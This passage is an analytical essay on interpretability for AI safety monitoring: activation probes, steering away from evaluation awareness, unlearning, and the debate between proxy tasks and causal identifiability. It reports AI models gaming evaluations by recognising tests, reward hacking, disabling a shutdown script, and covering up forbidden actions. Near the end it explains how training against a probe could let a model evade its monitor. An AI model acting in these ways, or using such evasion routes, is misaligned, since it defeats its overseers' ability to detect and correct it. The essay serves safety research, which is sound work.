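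When deception is rare, even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only 95 will be real. The probe can still serve as a first filter, so that a monitor that needs more compute has to read only about 1% of the responses. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) suggest this arrangement in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes looked for conversations that might lead to serious harm, and did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute. The probes were trained on synthetic text and generalized well to real conversations.

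In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing probe designs performed poorly when moved from short texts to long ones. This can happen if a probe averages its scores over all tokens. A harmful passage of 100 tokens, each scoring 5 against a background of 0, gives an average of 2.5 in a text of 200 tokens but 0.05 in a text of 10,000. New designs fixed the length problem, but the probes also needed more varied training data to be broadly reliable.

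Developers now want such monitors for agents too. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Its probes detect the signal in real time. If the signal reliably accompanies cheating, the probes work whether or not the title is right that models "know" they are cheating, and whether or not the signal plays any part in the decision to cheat.

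The second premise therefore holds up well, provided that "reliable" covers the inputs the monitor will receive. That condition is hard to meet. Klein's probes for the quality of a restaurant's service were accurate until someone rewrote the reviews to change only the opinion of the food. A monitor's users can seldom list all such changes in advance, and some of the people they monitor may be looking for one that makes the monitor fail.

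### When an edit counts as working

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that partial understanding is often enough to be useful. Their leading example is an edit to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nobody had a detailed account of how the model recognised tests or what it did with that information.

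This case fits the premise about edits, but it also shows how hard it is to tell whether an edit is working as intended. Several vectors completely stopped the model from saying that it was being tested, yet did not make it more likely to resort to blackmail in the test scenario. The model's statements alone therefore could not distinguish these vectors from the successful one. According to Google DeepMind, the main difficulty is showing that the behaviour changed because the model lost awareness of the test, and not as a side effect of the intervention. One check would be to apply the same vector in situations that the model already takes to be real. If misbehaviour rose just as much there, the vector would be doing something other than removing awareness of the test.

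Unlearning is a harder case for the premise. Developers edit a model to make it forget hazardous knowledge, and usually measure success by the model's accuracy on questions about that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had supposedly unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They compared individual neurons before and after the edit and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The more general forms of unlearning seemed to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the model's behaviour when it receives a particular kind of input.

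Whether such an edit works depends on its purpose. Hiding the knowledge may be enough for a company that only wants its chatbot to stop answering certain questions. It isn't enough for a developer about to publish the weights, because others can then retrain the model or alter its activations. The developer needs to know how the model would behave under interventions that nobody has tried yet, which low benchmark accuracy doesn't show. Some edits therefore require knowledge of the mechanism as much as any explanation does.

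### What an explanation has to supply

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward gave the best-known account of explanation in terms of intervention. On this account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Falling air pressure does help explain the storm. The relationship between cause and outcome must also be invariant, meaning that it holds under at least some interventions on the cause. The more interventions it holds under, the better the explanation.

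The statistician Galit Shmueli, in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), shows that the two aims can favour different models even when the true one is among the candidates. The expected squared error of a fitted model $\hat{f}$ on a new case has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat{f}(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is noise that no model can predict. Bias is error from having the wrong model, and variance is error from estimating the model from limited data. Someone who wants to explain tries to make the bias small, while someone who wants to predict tries to make the sum small and may accept more bias in exchange for less variance.

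Suppose $y = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 + \text{noise}$, where the two inputs are independent and the inputs and the noise each have a variance of 1. Leaving out $x_2$ adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the expected error, while estimating its coefficient from 50 examples adds about $1/50 = 0.02$. The false model without $x_2$ therefore predicts better on average. But if someone sets $x_2$ to 10, $y$ rises by 1 and the false model predicts no change. With 1,000 examples, estimating the coefficient adds only about 0.001, so the true model also predicts better. The two criteria conflict most when data are scarce. Interpretability researchers can generate as many activations as they like, but labelled examples of a model scheming or lying are much harder to obtain.

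Woodward's account supports the causal half of the fourth premise, but an explanation doesn't always need to identify the mechanism inside the network. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and hypothesised that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

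This is an explanation in Woodward's sense because it identifies a factor, the unclear priority of two instructions, and shows that changing that factor changes the behaviour. It doesn't refer to layers or directions. A further question, such as why the model sometimes put the maths first when the prompt left the matter open, might need an account of the model's internal computation. So the fourth premise should be that an explanation needs the causes at the level of the question. Those causes may be variables inside the network if the question is why this network wrote "are", but in the shutdown case they were in the prompt.

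Natural language autoencoders do not fit neatly under either criterion. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewarded only accurate reconstruction and did not directly encourage the descriptions to be readable or true, yet they became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

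By Woodward's standard, such a text does not yet explain what the model did. It might mention a belief that, like the inert gender neuron, is present in the activations but has no effect on the answer. The auditors evidently wanted more evidence, because they checked their findings in independent ways, including by changing the prompt. Agents equipped with the method also beat the baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. This is good evidence that the descriptions help an investigator find the right hypothesis.

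### Judging methods by proxy tasks

Based on such cases, Google DeepMind's team, which used to pursue complete reverse engineering of neural networks, now recommends that researchers start by choosing an ultimate goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers should then find a proxy task, measurable on today's models, where success would change their minds about whether they had made progress towards the goal. The team advises trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's reasoning, and using complicated ones only if these fail.

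The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is the main evidence for this advice. It spent much of 2024 improving how well they reconstructed activations for a given sparsity, but later found it hard to say what a lower reconstruction error meant. It learned more from testing them on tasks. It had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether the model has facts about a person or place.

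This position differs from the predictive view, although both distrust talk of true mechanisms. A proxy task can be an intervention. One of the team's examples is to test the claim that a single direction controls refusal by removing that direction and checking whether the model stops refusing. The team also considers an observed change in behaviour better evidence than a feature's causal score combined with a plausible description. But it rejects the idea that knowing the mechanism is valuable apart from such results, and argues that even ambitious reverse engineering should be validated on tasks.

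*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this standard selects for work that can compete with methods that ignore the network's internals, whether or not it produces understanding. Interpretability methods must meet that standard even though they require extra resources. The critique gives natural language autoencoders as an example of work that fails both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words, and the text may describe thoughts that the model never had. The risk of invented text is real, but "fails both" is too harsh given the audit results.

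A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post objects that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and asks whether Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be used for. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small practical steps. Google DeepMind leaves some room for curiosity but suggests setting a time limit in advance and then looking for a task that confirms the insight. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls ambitious, and says the best limit will vary. Its leading example, the work on evaluation awareness, doesn't quite fit this approach. That work began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and Lindsey's team found objective tasks helpful mainly as a final check.

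A year later, that team also changed its stated priorities. It had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science on how models think and generalise.

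One reason is that developers already need interpretability to understand misbehaviour, catch it in training and use, and anticipate how training will shape a model. Another is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate incidents, such as AI systems attacking real computers or trying to cover up forbidden actions.

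These priorities call for both criteria. Catching hidden misbehaviour is a monitoring problem, and prediction may be enough for it. Finding which features of the situation led a model to attack a real system requires identifying causes, which a probe that only predicts attacks won't do. The change of direction at both laboratories is evidence about what their researchers find useful under time pressure, but much weaker evidence about whether the older goal was attainable.

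### What a successful proxy rules out

Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic criterion "implicitly assumes what it seeks to avoid". Success on a proxy matters only if it is informative about the goal, and it is informative only if it rules out other accounts of what the method has found that would also pass the proxy but fail the goal. Identifiability concerns whether the evidence rules out those accounts.

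Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", while missing strategic deception. Suppose we think a detector is equally likely to track deception or just admissions. If every lie in the benchmark comes with an admission, the detector will pass in either case, so a perfect score would not change those odds, even on a larger benchmark of the same kind.

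Joshi and colleagues don't demand that researchers pin down everything. They propose that different tasks need different amounts:

| Task | What the evidence must fix | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | The representation up to an affine map | Any reversible linear mixing of the features, plus a constant |
| Steering | The subspace that belongs to each concept | The features within that subspace |
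| Knowledge editing | Each individual feature | The features' order and scale |

The first row follows from a line of algebra. Suppose the correct features are $h$ and a researcher has recovered $h' = Ah + b$, where $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix. Then for any linear classifier with weights $w$,

$$w^\top h = (A^{-\top}w)^\top h' - w^\top A^{-1} b$$

so a classifier with different weights and a different constant gives the same answers from $h'$. A monitor can therefore do without the true features.

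Steering needs more because it should change only the intended property. A vector made by subtracting average activations works in any linear coordinates, since $Ah + Av = A(h+v)$. But if the polite examples used to make a politeness vector are also more formal, the vector will change formality as well. Removing the formality component requires knowing which subspace represents formality. Knowledge editing must be even more specific, because an edit to a country's capital should not change its language, and both may lie in the same subspace.

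The table refines the argument from purpose, but it is only a proposal. Joshi and colleagues list the weakest requirements for reliable steering and editing as an open question. The first row guarantees only that a good classifier exists in the recovered features, not that training will find it, and Klein's probes went wrong because their training data favoured a mixture. The third row fits poorly with the finding by Hase and colleagues that the location of a fact barely predicts where an edit will work. However, Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edited facts can revert when someone paraphrases the question, so an edit that passes a simple test may still not do what its users want.

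### The pragmatists' answer

Pragmatists could accept the logic of the rebuttal and deny that it calls for a causal theory. Their advice already includes attacking one's own proxies and testing on different distributions. In the lie-detector example, a researcher needs only a second benchmark in which models lie without admitting it. Suppose a detector of deception would certainly pass, while a detector of admissions would have a 20% chance. A pass then raises the probability that it tracks deception from 50% to

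$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 83\%$$

Three independent tests of this kind would raise it above 99%. Nobody had to define a structural model or prove a theorem.

This is a good answer for rivals that someone has thought of, but it doesn't address a rival that would pass all the tests. Sutter and colleagues' false match for sentiment still worked when every noun and adjective was new, so a varied test set can fail to expose a mistaken account. A causal theory might help identify which variation is missing, such as cases where only one of two linked concepts changes.

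The theory is also limited, because its guarantees depend on assumptions that researchers often cannot check in a real language model. When probes built on autoencoder features failed on new data, Joshi and colleagues called this a failure of identification that their framework makes predictable. That would be more persuasive if someone had used the framework to predict beforehand which probes would fail. Without such a prediction, the failure fits the views of both pragmatists, who take it as a reason to test methods on tasks, and their critics, who take it as a reason to ask what the training data had determined.

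### Where the two sides expect different results

An experiment could distinguish the two views. Researchers would take a large set of probes that do equally well on several shifted test sets, and measure whether intervening on each probe's direction changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict. They would then test all the probes on a new kind of shift. If causal use matters for generalisation, the probes that passed the intervention test should predict more accurately than those that failed. A thoroughgoing pragmatist would expect the intervention test to add little, because the earlier test sets would already have captured most of what can be predicted.

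The difference should be larger if developers train a model against its monitor. A probe on the neuron described earlier, which tracks a property but feeds into nothing, might be a perfect monitor before such training. But if training penalises the model whenever the probe raises an alarm, it can silence the neuron by changing its incoming weights, without changing the model's behaviour. If the model uses the monitored representation, removing it would change the model's behaviour unless the information were encoded in some other way. That may well happen, so causal use offers no guarantee, but it should make evasion harder. Test sets collected before the training cannot reveal this difference, because both probes do equally well on them. Pragmatists could include the training in the proxy task, which would be a fair test but would require retraining the model for each monitor.

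Combinations of edits are a third way to compare the criteria. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits to individual facts don't combine reliably, whereas task vectors, which are differences in weights between a fine-tuned model and the original, can often be added together. If researchers knew that two edits changed separate variables, and how later layers used those variables, they could predict the joint effect without testing it. Someone who relies on proxy tasks has to test the combinations, and 100 edits already form 4,950 pairs.
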